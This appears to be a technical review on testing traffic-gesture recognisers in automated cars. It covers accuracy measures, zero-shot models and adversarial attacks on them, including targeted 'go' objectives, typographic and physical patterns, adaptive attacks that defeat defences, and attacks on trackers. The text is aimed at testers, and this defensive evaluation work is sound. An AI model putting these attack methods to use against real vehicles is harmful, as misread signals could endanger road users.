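An average over all clips mostly measures the common classes. In the police videos that Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, used, the officer makes no gesture more than half the time, so a program that always answered "no gesture" would be right 56.6% of the time. The F1 score exposes such a program. For each class it combines precision, the share of the program's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of real examples that it finds:

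F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "no gesture" has a macro-F1 of 8.0%.

A model can have a high macro-F1 and still recognise some classes poorly. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a test on roadside video, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro-F1 of 80.4% for road users' movements. Its F1 was 85.6% for left turns and 87.1% for right turns, but 67.8% for slowing or stopping and 70.5% for starting to move, both of which are very important for planning.

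For a car, the tester should also separate errors that would make it go when it should stop from errors that would make it stop when it could go. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026), a paper on reading traffic signals, reports these as a "false-go" rate and a "false-stop" rate. Both are needed because a model can achieve a low false-go rate by nearly always answering "stop". The model with the lowest false-go rate in the paper's comparison had a false-stop rate of 49% and no fully correct answers.

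### Eight acted clips

Bossen and colleagues recorded one actor in a closed room, against a white wall and one to two metres from a camera at about dashcam height. The eight clips lasted one to four seconds and included "reverse", "follow" and "hail". Two combined an instruction to stop with a signal to other traffic. The researchers cut the clips into eight-frame pieces, each about a quarter of a second long, and asked each model to choose from nine answers. They tested only models that could run without internet access, which ruled out ChatGPT-4o.

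For comparison, licensed drivers described the gestures in writing, and the researchers converted these descriptions into the same nine classes. The researchers also asked the models for captions and measured each caption's similarity to a reference description as the cosine between numerical representations of the two texts.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Average caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
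| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

VideoLLaMA3, the best of the three, recognised "stop" and "hail" fairly well, with F1 above 0.70 for each. But it confused "reverse" with "stop", an error that could leave a car blocking an ambulance. Recall equals accuracy for every model, so the overall F1 scores are probably averages weighted by class frequency and not directly comparable with macro-F1.

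The caption scores are much less informative. No combination of model and prompt averaged above 0.59, but even the human experts averaged only 0.54. Of the three models, VideoLLaMA2 was the worst classifier but had the highest average similarity. Two captions can agree on the arm, the palm and the direction of the person's gaze and differ only in "stop" and "go", which would barely change the similarity score.

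In a third test, a participant acted out the captions for the "reverse" clip, and the researchers compared the participant's poses with those in the original. The reference description produced the smallest error, about 300 on their scale, compared with about 400 for the VideoLLaMA models and 600 for Qwen2.

The actor was close, alone and in front of a plain white wall. Failure in these conditions gives no reason to trust the models on a street. They would not necessarily do worse there, because a street offers clues that the wall lacks, such as a uniform, cones or halted traffic. A quarter of a second is also very little time to read a gesture, which may have lowered the humans' scores too.

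The test cannot establish an error rate for any gesture. The actor performed most of them once, so the score for "reverse" describes one performance by one person, and the 62 pieces are far from 62 independent trials. Accuracy can also vary widely between people, as it did when Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, tested a detector of drunken speech on each of 18 speakers after training it on the other 17. A gesture test should hold out people in the same way. Bossen and colleagues also published 18 videos of police directing traffic during a bicycle race, but did not label them or test the models on them.

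### Gestures on real streets

In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined why models misread gestures. They used JAAD, a public collection of 346 short videos of pedestrians and vehicles, and found explicit gestures towards the vehicle in only 23. They gave GPT-4o frames from these 23 videos, from 23 in which people only looked at the vehicle, and from 23 in which people did neither. The model had to answer 1 for a clear gesture towards the vehicle, 0 for none and 0.5 if unsure. They worded the question three ways and took the majority answer.

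GPT-4o was wrong or unsure on 21 of the 23 videos with gestures. In 16 of those 21, the gesture was quick and subtle, often a hand raised no higher than the waist or chest, where it blended in with clothing or ordinary movement. The model was also wrong or unsure on 26 of the 46 videos without gestures. Some of these showed people adjusting a hat or holding a phone, and others showed people looking at the car or crossing in front of it.

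Tran and colleagues also analysed the model's own explanations, which included poor visibility, crowds, rain on the windscreen and doubt about whom a gesture was for. These are weaker evidence than the researchers' viewing of the videos, because a model's explanation may not describe what determined its answer. The labels were also imperfect. One video was labelled "nod", but the researcher could not find the nod after watching repeatedly. Test sets for subtle gestures need several people to label each clip, and a record of where they disagree.

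It may be impossible to be certain whom a gesture is for with a camera alone. Greer and colleagues point out that a person directing traffic usually makes this clear by facing a driver and blowing a whistle or shouting, and they suggest adding microphones.

### Newer tests and larger models

GPT-4o did far better when the gestures were clear. Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026), in *SafeGesture*, took 600 public photographs of six distinct hand gestures, including an open palm, a fist and a thumbs-up, and paired each with eight descriptions of a setting. The model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, ranging from an immediate stop to no action. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time, and 47.7% when the setting was a road with moving vehicles.

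Telling the model which gesture was shown raised the figure from 53.3% to only 56.2%, so its main difficulty was working out what the gesture required. In 20.4% of all cases it recognised the gesture but failed to intervene when it should have, and in 2.9% it intervened unnecessarily.

The response scores depend on what Kim and colleagues counted as correct, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they decided that a thumbs-up on a road with moving vehicles calls for a warning or closer monitoring. Four of the six gestures on that road have the same correct response, so a program that always gave it would score 67% there, well above GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues also report no human score for comparison. The benchmark has 4,800 items but only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, and photographs don't show movement.

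The version of GPT-4o in that test dates from August 2024. Two 2026 papers report how newer models did on other questions about traffic, but neither covers gestures. In *OmniTraffic*, Gemini-3-Pro scored 72.4%, the best of 11 models, while ten people without special training averaged 92.9%. *Generalist Meets Specialists* reports multiple-choice scores on traffic video of 70.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, 64.5% for GPT-5.5 and 55.9% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39 describe small models from 2024 and early 2025, and it is still an open question how well current large models read moving gestures.

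### Recognisers trained on labelled gestures

Supervised recognisers, which train on labelled examples of every class, do much better on their fixed list of classes. Li and colleagues' RSC-GestureNet recognises eight commands used by Chinese traffic police, plus "no gesture". A separate program first locates 17 points on the officer's body in each frame and gives each point a confidence score. The network then gives less weight to uncertain points and combines the last 32 frames, about two seconds of video. It never uses later frames, which a moving car would not have. On the official test videos, which were not used to set the system's thresholds, it reached 93.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 91.7%.

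"Stop" had the lowest F1 of any class, at 85.7%. The system recognised 91.0% of the "stop" examples, labelled 8.5% "no gesture" and mistook about 0.5% for another command. Training had included an extra penalty for confusing "stop" with commands to move. Li and colleagues consider "no gesture" the less harmful mistake, but at a green light that mistake also lets the car drive on. Many of these errors occurred as the officer was moving into or out of the signal, so some may amount to a short delay.

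Li and colleagues also tested seven kinds of degraded input, such as missing body points, suppressed arm positions and skipped frames, at three strengths. The average macro-F1 was still 90.2% at the greatest strength. But these tests altered the body points after the first program had located them. When the researchers darkened excerpts from three test videos and located the points again, macro-F1 was 81.0%. With motion blur, it was 88.0%. A developer should degrade the picture as well as the data extracted from it, since darkness and blur affect the camera first. An attack is a harder test than ordinary degradation because the attacker chooses changes intended to cause an error.

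In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) trained a recogniser to sort pedestrians' gestures into four classes: "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture". It classified 87% of clips correctly. They had selected 180 of 361 clips, leaving out ambiguous gestures, and each clip showed one pedestrian with the background cropped away. Such a selection tends to remove the kind of subtle movements that GPT-4o failed to recognise on real streets. Even so, "stop" overlapped with "thank and greet", because the hand is in nearly the same position in both.

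### Which activities to label

A developer can collect labelled examples of an officer's or flagger's signals, because these are fairly standard and anyone can act them out. The evidence supports doing so for activities where a mistake could kill someone. In *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, a 50-million-parameter model trained on labelled traffic signals clearly outperformed zero-shot models with 30 to 35 billion parameters on all four main measures.

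No list will cover everything, though. Bossen's master's thesis, *Enhancing Visual-Language Models in Zero-Shot Pedestrian Navigation Gesture Recognition* (2025), describes a bus driver who uses a hand to warn a cyclist about a pedestrian hidden from view. The gesture does not look like a standard "stop", and even a huge set of labelled gestures would probably not include it. Bossen argues that a model with general knowledge could in theory work out what the gesture means. In Bossen's tests, however, VideoLLaMA3 had F1 scores of only 0.02 to 0.06, even with aids such as drawing the person's pose onto the video.

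A developer can label the critical signals and leave the rest to zero-shot recognition, but has to test both kinds of class together. Once "stop" and "no gesture" are seen classes, the recogniser's bias towards seen classes may lead it to classify the bus driver's warning as "no gesture". A test that offers only unseen classes as answers would miss that error.

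## Attacking the zero-shot recogniser in tests

Once the recogniser scores reasonably well on ordinary inputs, a tester can measure how much an attack lowers that score. The result depends on the attacker as well as the model, so the tester first has to decide what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and which wrong answers count as a successful attack.

### Choosing the attacker

White-box attacks are the best place to start, even though few real attackers will have a copy of a car's software. They come closest to finding the worst error that the perturbation budget allows, and the result does not depend on the software staying secret. The attacker in such a test should know everything between the camera and the planner, including any image resizing, any defence and the calibration offset. A black-box test can then show how much protection secrecy adds. *CAVALRY-V* (2025),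 which uses a substitute model to build attacks on video-language models, calls black-box attacks the most realistic threat to deployed systems. That fairly describes an outsider, but a failed attack may mean that the substitute was poor, not that the target is robust.

Most tests alter pixels, but a recogniser that works from text also takes that text as an input. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) covers attacks on CLIP's text network, which turns class names into numbers. In a car, the class names would normally be stored in the software, and anyone able to edit them could probably do more harm in other ways than by renaming a gesture.

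Adding words to the scene is easier for an attacker. In a typographic attack, someone places a written word in the picture, and the model classifies the word instead of the object. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that this succeeds far more often against CLIP than against standard image classifiers, because CLIP learns to respond to a concept in writing as well as in pictures. For a car, an example would be a road worker with "GO" printed on a jacket. A limit on brightness changes doesn't cover this attack, so it needs its own test. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) includes typographic attacks in an audit of 22 vision-language models. Printed patches and other changes to the physical scene are best tested on the whole vehicle.

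An untargeted attack counts any wrong answer as a success, and it usually finds the error that takes the least effort. For a road worker's "stop", that might be a different signal to stop, which would do no harm. The tester of a car cares about the answers that set it moving, and can attack those directly by increasing

danger(x) = best adjusted score among the "go" classes − best adjusted score among all other classes

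Here "adjusted" means after subtracting the calibration offset from the seen classes. The value is positive exactly when the model outputs a "go" class.

The attack has to work on the rule that the car will use, including the offset. In the road worker example, with an offset of 0.1, the danger value is −0.06 for the original picture and 0.02 after the attack swaps the scores of "stop" and "come forward", so the attack has succeeded. If the tester leaves out the offset, the seen class "waving hello" scores highest, the danger value is −0.08, and the same altered picture looks harmless.

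### Attribute-based recognisers

*A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2020) presents an early benchmark for these attacks. The study used three white-box attacks on ALE, an established model that scores how well a picture matches each class description. Some of the attacks turned wrong answers into right ones, which can happen when an attack pushes the model away from its current answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

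Such corrections can hide damage. If a model classifies 60 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack spoils 30 of those answers but corrects 5 others, accuracy falls by only 25 points. Yucel and colleagues therefore examined how individual answers changed, and left out unseen classes on which the model had scored zero before the attack. The same rule would leave out an officer's gesture that the recogniser never identifies. An attack cannot lower the score for that gesture, but the car is still in danger because the recogniser misses it.

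Peng and colleagues carried out the most detailed study so far, on three models: ReZSL, PSVMA and ZeroMamba. They used photographs of animals, birds and scenes. Their first attack was projected gradient descent on the loss that ReZSL also uses in training. Let a be the attributes predicted from the picture, d_c the description of class c, and τ a scaling factor learned in training. The model's probability for the correct class y, and the loss, are

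p(y) = exp(τ · cos(a, d_y)) / Σ_c exp(τ · cos(a, d_c))

L = −log p(y)

The sum runs over all the classes the model may choose from. The attack raises L to lower the correct class's share of the total, without targeting any particular other class.

When only unseen classes were possible answers, one step of the attack lowered ReZSL's accuracy on unseen animals from 68.0% to 67.2%, and five steps lowered it to 0.0%. The other two models' accuracy fell to 0.1% or less, and the results on birds and scenes were the same.

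The size of these changes is hard to judge because Peng and colleagues give the perturbation budget only as the symbol ε, without a number, though they describe the altered pictures as looking almost the same as the originals. They mention staying within the budget either by trimming the result or by dividing the budget equally among the steps. If the budget was divided, a single step would use all of it. If the result was trimmed, five steps could move each pixel further than one step could, and the collapse between one and five steps would partly reflect a larger change. A developer therefore can't use these figures to work out how much interference an attribute-based recogniser tolerates.

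#### Why the first generalised result overstated the damage

In generalised tests, researchers usually combine the accuracy on unseen classes, U, with the accuracy on seen classes, S, in a harmonic mean:

H = 2 × U × S / (U + S)

This score is zero whenever either accuracy is zero. ReZSL had an H of 71.0% on unaltered animal photographs, and the five-step attack lowered it to 0.0%. Accuracy on the seen classes fell from 84.8% to 0.0%, but the model still classified 37.5% of the unseen animals correctly, down from 61.1%.

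The calibration offset explains much of this difference. The loss does not include it, but the final decision subtracts it from the score of every seen class. ReZSL's offset was 3.8, evidently applied to scores already multiplied by the scaling factor, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. When the attack lowered the correct seen class's score, the offset lowered it further and an unseen class scored highest. When the attack raised a wrong seen class above the correct unseen one, the offset often corrected the error.

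Peng and colleagues then searched for the offset that gave the best score on the attacked pictures. With an offset of 0.8 instead of 3.8, ReZSL classified 31.5% of unseen and 35.9% of seen animals correctly, and H recovered to 33.6%. The altered pictures still contained usable information, and the researchers call the original result a "spurious" success.

| Model, on animal photographs | H before attack | H after five steps, original offset | H after five steps, best offset | H after bias attack, best offset |
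|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReZSL | 71.0% | 0.0% | 33.6% | 4.1% |
| PSVMA | 76.5% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| ZeroMamba | 73.0% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |

The recovery was not general. ZeroMamba regained very little, and ReZSL recovered to only 17.4% on birds and 4.6% on scenes. The recovery also would not help a car much, because the search for the best offset used attacked pictures with known correct labels, whereas a car on the road has one offset and no labels. An officer's "stop" might well be a seen class, and seen classes were the ones that fell to zero. The 33.6% measures how much information the attack left in the picture, but the result at the original offset is the relevant one for the risk to a car.

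More could be recovered after ten attack steps (37.4%) than after five (33.6%), although a stronger attack should not leave a model better off. The attack was probably optimising the wrong objective, because its loss did not include the offset.

#### Attacking the balance between seen and unseen classes

The second attack of Peng and colleagues raises the model's bias towards seen classes. Its loss is the average score of the seen classes minus the average score of the unseen ones:

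L = average of cos(a, d_c) over seen classes − average of cos(a, d_c) over unseen classes

This formula does not use the correct label, so the attacker does not need to know what the picture shows. After five steps, ReZSL's H was 4.1% even at the best offset, and after ten steps it was 2.9%.

Accuracy on seen classes fell to 3.2%, even though the attack raised the bias towards them. The formula suggests why. A cosine is the dot product of two lists scaled to length one, so the loss equals the scaled attribute list multiplied by a fixed list, which is the average seen description minus the average unseen one. The attack therefore pushes the attributes of every picture in the same direction, whether it shows a seal or a giraffe. Changing the offset only moves the boundary between seen and unseen classes, so it cannot restore the differences within each group.

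Peng and colleagues confirmed this by trying the whole range of offsets. They plotted accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen classes and measured the area under the curve. ReZSL's area was 62.1% before any attack, 15.2% after five steps of the first attack and 0.4% after five steps of the bias attack.

#### Corrupting the attributes and keeping the label

Peng and colleagues also attacked the attributes themselves. This loss is the average squared difference between the attributes that the model predicts for the altered picture x′ and for the original x:

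L = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ(x′) − aᵢ(x))²

On unseen animals, ten attack steps raised ReZSL's attribute error from 0.0160 to 0.0441. A second version of the attack allowed only changes that left the model's predicted class the same. The error still rose, but less, to 0.0220 after five steps and 0.0221 after ten.

The road worker example shows how both can be true. If an attacker lowers "arm raised" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other two attributes alone, "stop" still scores higher than "come forward", by 0.63 to 0.54, because both descriptions include a raised arm. The label is correct even though the model barely detects the raised arm.

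A monitor that checks only the label would miss this attack. The attack matters if the planner uses the attributes directly, or if an investigator later reads them as the reason for the car's decision. A tester should record attribute errors as well as wrong labels whenever another part of the car uses the attributes.

An attacker can also prepare a perturbation for classes without having pictures of them. *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models* builds universal perturbations (fixed patterns that work on many pictures) from parts linked to attributes. Because classes share attributes, both the recogniser and the attack can generalise to unseen classes.

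### From photographs to human activities

CLIP-type models have no hand-written attributes, but white-box attacks defeat them just as thoroughly. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested CLIP on 3,783 single frames from the UCF101 videos of human activities. CLIP chose the right activity for 61.6% of the frames before the attack and 0.0% after a 100-step attack with a budget of 4 brightness levels. *SS-TPT* (2026) reports that a much weaker attack, with seven steps and a budget of a single level, cut the accuracy of another version of CLIP from 58.9% to 0.1%.

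These are the closest published results to an attack on zero-shot activity recognition, since CLIP had to match the frames to activity names without training on labelled UCF101 clips. But the attacks were on still pictures, and most UCF101 activities can be recognised from one frame, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could reverse the recogniser's reading of a gesture whose meaning depends on motion.

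*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recognisers on whole videos, using 100 clips from Kinetics-400 and a perturbation budget of 8 levels. Averaged over many attacks, the accuracy of ActionCLIP, which matches video to text, fell from 66.9% to 18.5%. UniFormerV2, the most accurate model on unaltered clips, fell from 86.7% to 27.0%, while TAdaFormer, the most resistant, fell from 80.0% to 40.4%. A developer therefore can't choose a robust recogniser by its accuracy on unaltered clips. Kinetics-400 is a standard training set for such models, so this was not a test on unseen activities.

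Averaging over the attacks makes the models look safer than they are. Without a defence, a repeated gradient attack left 5.2% of answers correct across all the models, while an attack that bends the image slightly left 67.0%. A real attacker would use the gradient attack, so the fairer measure counts a clip as resistant only if every attack fails on it.

### Recognisers that use body points

Some recognisers, such as the one by Li and colleagues for Chinese traffic police, classify only the movement of body points that a first program has located. Researchers call these points a skeleton and have studied attacks on skeleton-based recognisers separately.

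A brightness limit has no meaning for a list of joint positions, so the perturbation budget has to change. If an attack moves joints independently, a forearm may change length from one frame to the next, and a simple check would catch it. *Bones of Contention* (2025) therefore limits changes in bone length and requires smooth motion over time. Its attack concentrates on a few important joints, and its tests cover ten recognisers. Shum's *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) searches for natural-looking movements that the recogniser misclassifies, instead of adding noise.

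The main difficulty for an attacker here is access. Most of these attacks edit the joint positions, which in a car exist only inside the software. An outsider would have to alter the picture so that the first program places the joints wrongly, which is harder and needs its own test. Shum's movements are natural, so a person might be able to perform the misleading gesture in front of the camera, although reproducing a computed movement exactly would be difficult.

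Black-box attacks have been less successful on skeletons than on images. *TASAR* (2024) found that earlier skeleton attacks transferred poorly between models and improved transfer by smoothing the loss during the attack. Its benchmark covers seven recognisers, ten attacks and three datasets.

Zero-shot versions of these recognisers usually match a movement's features to text. As *Zero-Shot Skeleton-Based Action Recognition With Prototype-Guided Feature Alignment* (2025) explains, the match is imperfect even without an attacker, because the model learned the link between movement and text only from the classes it saw in training. An attacker could exploit this by pushing the movement's features towards the wrong text, but the attacks described above targeted recognisers with fixed lists of classes.

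### Video-language models and driving

Outsiders can also attack models that answer questions about a video, though published results vary widely. The attack by Lu and colleagues needs only the public video model on which the target is built, and it misled both task-specific models and video-language models in tests covering 24 video tasks. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) used a substitute model trained on still images and reports an average success rate of about 58% on two sets of video questions.

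*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found much smaller effects. Its untargeted attacks lowered classification scores by 5.2% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored slightly higher on the attacked videos than on the originals. The attacks were probably poorly suited to Claude 4 Sonnet, so this result is weak evidence that the model would resist an attack designed for it.

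How a test set was built can push results in the other direction. *VMDT* (2025) provides 1,523 pairs of original and attacked videos, with multiple-choice questions on action recognition and four other tasks. Every attacked video had already misled at least one of three substitute models. This makes the set useful for comparing models, but a model's error rate on it is not the chance that a new attack will succeed.

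Two studies come close to the driving case. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares a sequence of images with two descriptions, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and alters the images until they match the other description better. This is a zero-shot decision with two classes, and a wrong answer would matter for planning, but the classes describe the whole scene, not what a person in it is doing. Bin Jahlan and colleagues alter only selected frames of a driving video and look for perturbations that still work when the prompt is worded differently, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the car's prompt.

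Nobody appears to have published a test of an attack on a zero-shot recogniser of human activities in driving, either on recorded road video or in a moving car. Zhang and colleagues' warning about such an attack therefore rests on results from related problems. Those results make it very likely that a white-box attack would defeat an undefended recogniser, since the accuracy of both attribute-based models and CLIP fell to almost zero. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker without access to the model's internals would succeed, and they don't show how often the resulting error would be to read "stop" as "come forward".

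### How an attack test can mislead

The easiest way to get a reassuring result is to test with a weak attack. TTC, a defence introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), alters each incoming picture to try to undo an attacker's change. On photographs of everyday objects, Kim and Um found that the same CLIP model with TTC was 78.8% accurate against a one-step attack with a budget of 1, but 26.3% accurate against a 100-step attack with a budget of 4.

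A defence can also make the attack fail without making the model safer. Gradient attacks calculate how small changes to the pixels would alter the model's answer, which requires the answer to vary smoothly with the pixels. If a defence rounds values, compresses the picture or makes random choices, the computed gradient may be zero or point in a useless direction. The attack then fails, although harmful changes still exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

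An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If one step of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker runs that step normally but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. Kim and Um used an adaptive attack on their own defence, MAC, which classifies several altered copies of a picture and combines the results. The table gives the remaining accuracy, averaged over ten datasets. R-TPT, the third defence, adjusts the text prompt for each picture.

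| Defence added to CLIP | Carlini and Wagner's attack | AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks | 100-step gradient attack | DI²-FGSM, with random resizing | Attack adapted to MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 42.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| R-TPT | 41.4% | 43.4% | 37.5% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MAC | 47.5% | 47.4% | 45.2% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

If Carlini and Wagner's attack were the only one tested, all three defences would score about the same. The 100-step attack reveals TTC's weakness, and the adapted attack cuts MAC from 45.2% to 17.5%. R-TPT's worst result is slightly better than MAC's, but nobody had adapted an attack to R-TPT, so that ranking isn't reliable either. DI²-FGSM did more damage to MAC than the other standard attacks, perhaps because a perturbation that survives random resizing also survives in MAC's altered copies.

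Many papers leave out the adaptive attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) builds its attacks on CLIP alone and then applies the defences, on the grounds that real attackers may have the public model but not know what protects it. Such an attacker is plausible, but the paper calls the setting "white-box", which could lead readers to expect a worst case. For a car that stays in service for years, testers should assume that attackers will eventually learn about the defence. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that testing with attacks not designed around a defence can overestimate robustness, and their own results varied greatly with the attack. Rotating the video raised accuracy from 9.2% to 58.0% against one attack, but only from 5.2% to 14.0% against a repeated gradient attack.

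Some simple checks can reveal a faulty attack. More steps or a larger budget should never raise the model's accuracy, and with an unlimited budget accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. If any of these checks fails, the tester should repair the attack before drawing conclusions about the recogniser. For example, ReZSL scored higher after ten steps than after five, which is a warning that the attack may be faulty.

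For a generalised recogniser, the tester should report results at the offset the car will use, separately for seen and unseen classes, and then at the best offset after the attack. The first results describe the car's behaviour, and the second help an engineer decide whether a different offset could improve recognition or whether the attack has destroyed the information in the picture.

Even when the attack is sound, average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a test has 20 activities with 50 clips each, and under attack the recogniser remains correct on 47 clips of every activity except "stop", where it remains correct on 7. Its average accuracy is 90%, although the attack defeats 43 of the 50 "stop" clips. Plinskiy and colleagues used 100 clips to represent a set with 400 classes, so at least 300 classes had no clip. Engineers can use a test of this size to compare models, but not to show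 that the recogniser withstands attack on any particular activity.

For each activity that should keep the car stopped, the tester can count how many clips an attack turns into a "go" class at perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Alongside average accuracy, the tester should report the smallest budget that turns any "stop" clip into "come forward", because two recognisers with the same accuracy under attack may differ greatly in that budget.

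## Testing whether a fooled model changes what the vehicle does

An attack can make a perception model err in most frames without changing how the car moves. Wang, Luo and colleagues found this with stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They used three leading attacks that make a detector miss a stop sign against four detectors, and ran the results through a complete driving system in a simulator. The best attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but the simulated car still obeyed the sign in every run, under every attack, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

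Part of this gap comes from how the 71.2% was calculated. It is an average over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres that detector also missed an ordinary sign. An unattacked sign scored the same way would have reached about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The rest of the gap comes from the software that receives the detector's output.

### Why errors die out before the wheels

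A car uses a program called a tracker to link detections of the same object across camera frames, so it does not act on any single frame. The tracker also estimates the object's position and speed. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes common settings for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The tracker adds a new object after the detector finds it in six frames, and drops a known object after 60 frames, or two seconds, without a detection. To erase a sign that the car is already tracking, an attacker has to make the detector miss it in 60 consecutive frames. If the attack works on 90% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of that is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Even if it works on 98% of frames, the chance is about 30%.

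The view also changes as the car approaches. A printed pattern that fills much of the image at 5 metres may cover only a few pixels at 40, and it has to work at the distances where the car decides whether to brake. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 metres. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car needed to brake, and misses at closer range came too late to matter.

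Other sensors and planning rules can also compensate for errors. Lidar can detect a person the camera model has missed, and the car can still obey a stop sign on its map if the camera fails to see it. These protections are weaker for gestures, because maps don't show where an officer will be directing traffic and lidar is poorly suited to recognising hand signals. Remembering earlier detections also helps less, because an officer's signal can change at any moment, while a stop sign's meaning stays the same. The reassuring results for stop signs may therefore not carry over to an activity recogniser.

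An attacker may achieve more than these results show. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and how a sign grows in the picture, the share of runs in which the car broke the rule rose by around 70 percentage points.

Jia and colleagues attacked the tracker by slightly shifting the detected outline of an object. The tracker matched the shifted outline to the known object and inferred that the object was moving in that direction. Once the attack stopped, the real object no longer matched the predicted position. The false track could then continue for two seconds, and the tracker took six frames to accept the real object as a new one. On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed only two or three altered frames on average. With three consecutive frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only erased the object.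 The study did not use the altered video to drive a vehicle, but planners act on errors of this kind, such as a parked car that seems to pull out or a car ahead that seems to leave the lane.

### Counting misread frames

Suppose a planner acts on a gesture only if the recogniser reports it in at least 8 of 10 frames. If the recogniser misreads each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it misreads enough of them is

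P = Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 8, 9 and 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 10.

| Share of frames misread | Chance that at least 8 of 10 are misread |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 2.7 million |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 93% |

The rule almost eliminates occasional random errors and protects well against an attack that works on 60% of frames, but it gives almost no protection against one that works on 90%. An improvement in the attack that looks modest on a benchmark can therefore have a large effect on what the car does.

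The table covers a single group of ten frames, but a real approach has more. Thirty frames make three separate groups of ten, and at a 60% error rate, the chance that at least one group passes the test is 1 − 0.83³, or about 42%. The chance is higher if the planner checks the latest ten frames every time a new one arrives.

The weakest assumption here is that errors in different frames are independent. That may be roughly true of errors caused by random camera noise, but two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same pattern from nearly the same place. If the pattern causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next.

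With the same average error rate of 60%, the chance that the planner acts on the errors can vary widely. If errors are independent, the chance is 17% for one group of ten frames. Suppose instead that a pattern fails at long and short range but misleads the model in every frame of the middle 60% of the approach. Over 30 frames, that makes 18 errors in a row, and the planner is certain to act on them. If a pattern always works in some lighting and never in other lighting, and the lighting is right on 60% of days, the chance is 60%. A tester therefore needs to record the order in which errors occur and their distance from the car, as well as their average rate.

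### Pedestrians in patterned shirts

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested persistence directly. They tried to make a car stop for a nonexistent stop sign by putting a misleading pattern on pedestrians' shirts. The pattern was a picture of a red camellia, a flower that looks a little like a stop sign, with an adversarial perturbation added. They developed it using YOLOv5, a public object detector, and used it against a different model.

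The researchers ran the tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Of the 27 driving agents (programs that drive the simulated car) they considered, only SimLingo stopped fully at stop signs and drove on when there was none. SimLingo uses a language model to interpret the camera image, and its text output let the researchers count how often it reported a stop sign or a pedestrian. They removed the real stop sign from a junction and replaced it with one or two pedestrians. When there were two, each wore half of the picture, and the halves lined up from the car's camera view.

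The pedestrians stood still in half of the set-ups. In the others, they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer. A run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely while the agent was reporting a stop sign. Stops caused by the pedestrians themselves did not count.

| Picture on the shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
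|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Flower only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Flower with perturbation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With one pedestrian standing still, the agent wrongly reported a stop sign 18.2 times per run when the pedestrian's shirt carried the perturbed flower and 10.1 times when the shirt was plain, but the extra errors never brought the car to a full stop. With two walking pedestrians, the car slowed down repeatedly as it approached, and a further report near the junction could then bring it to a halt.

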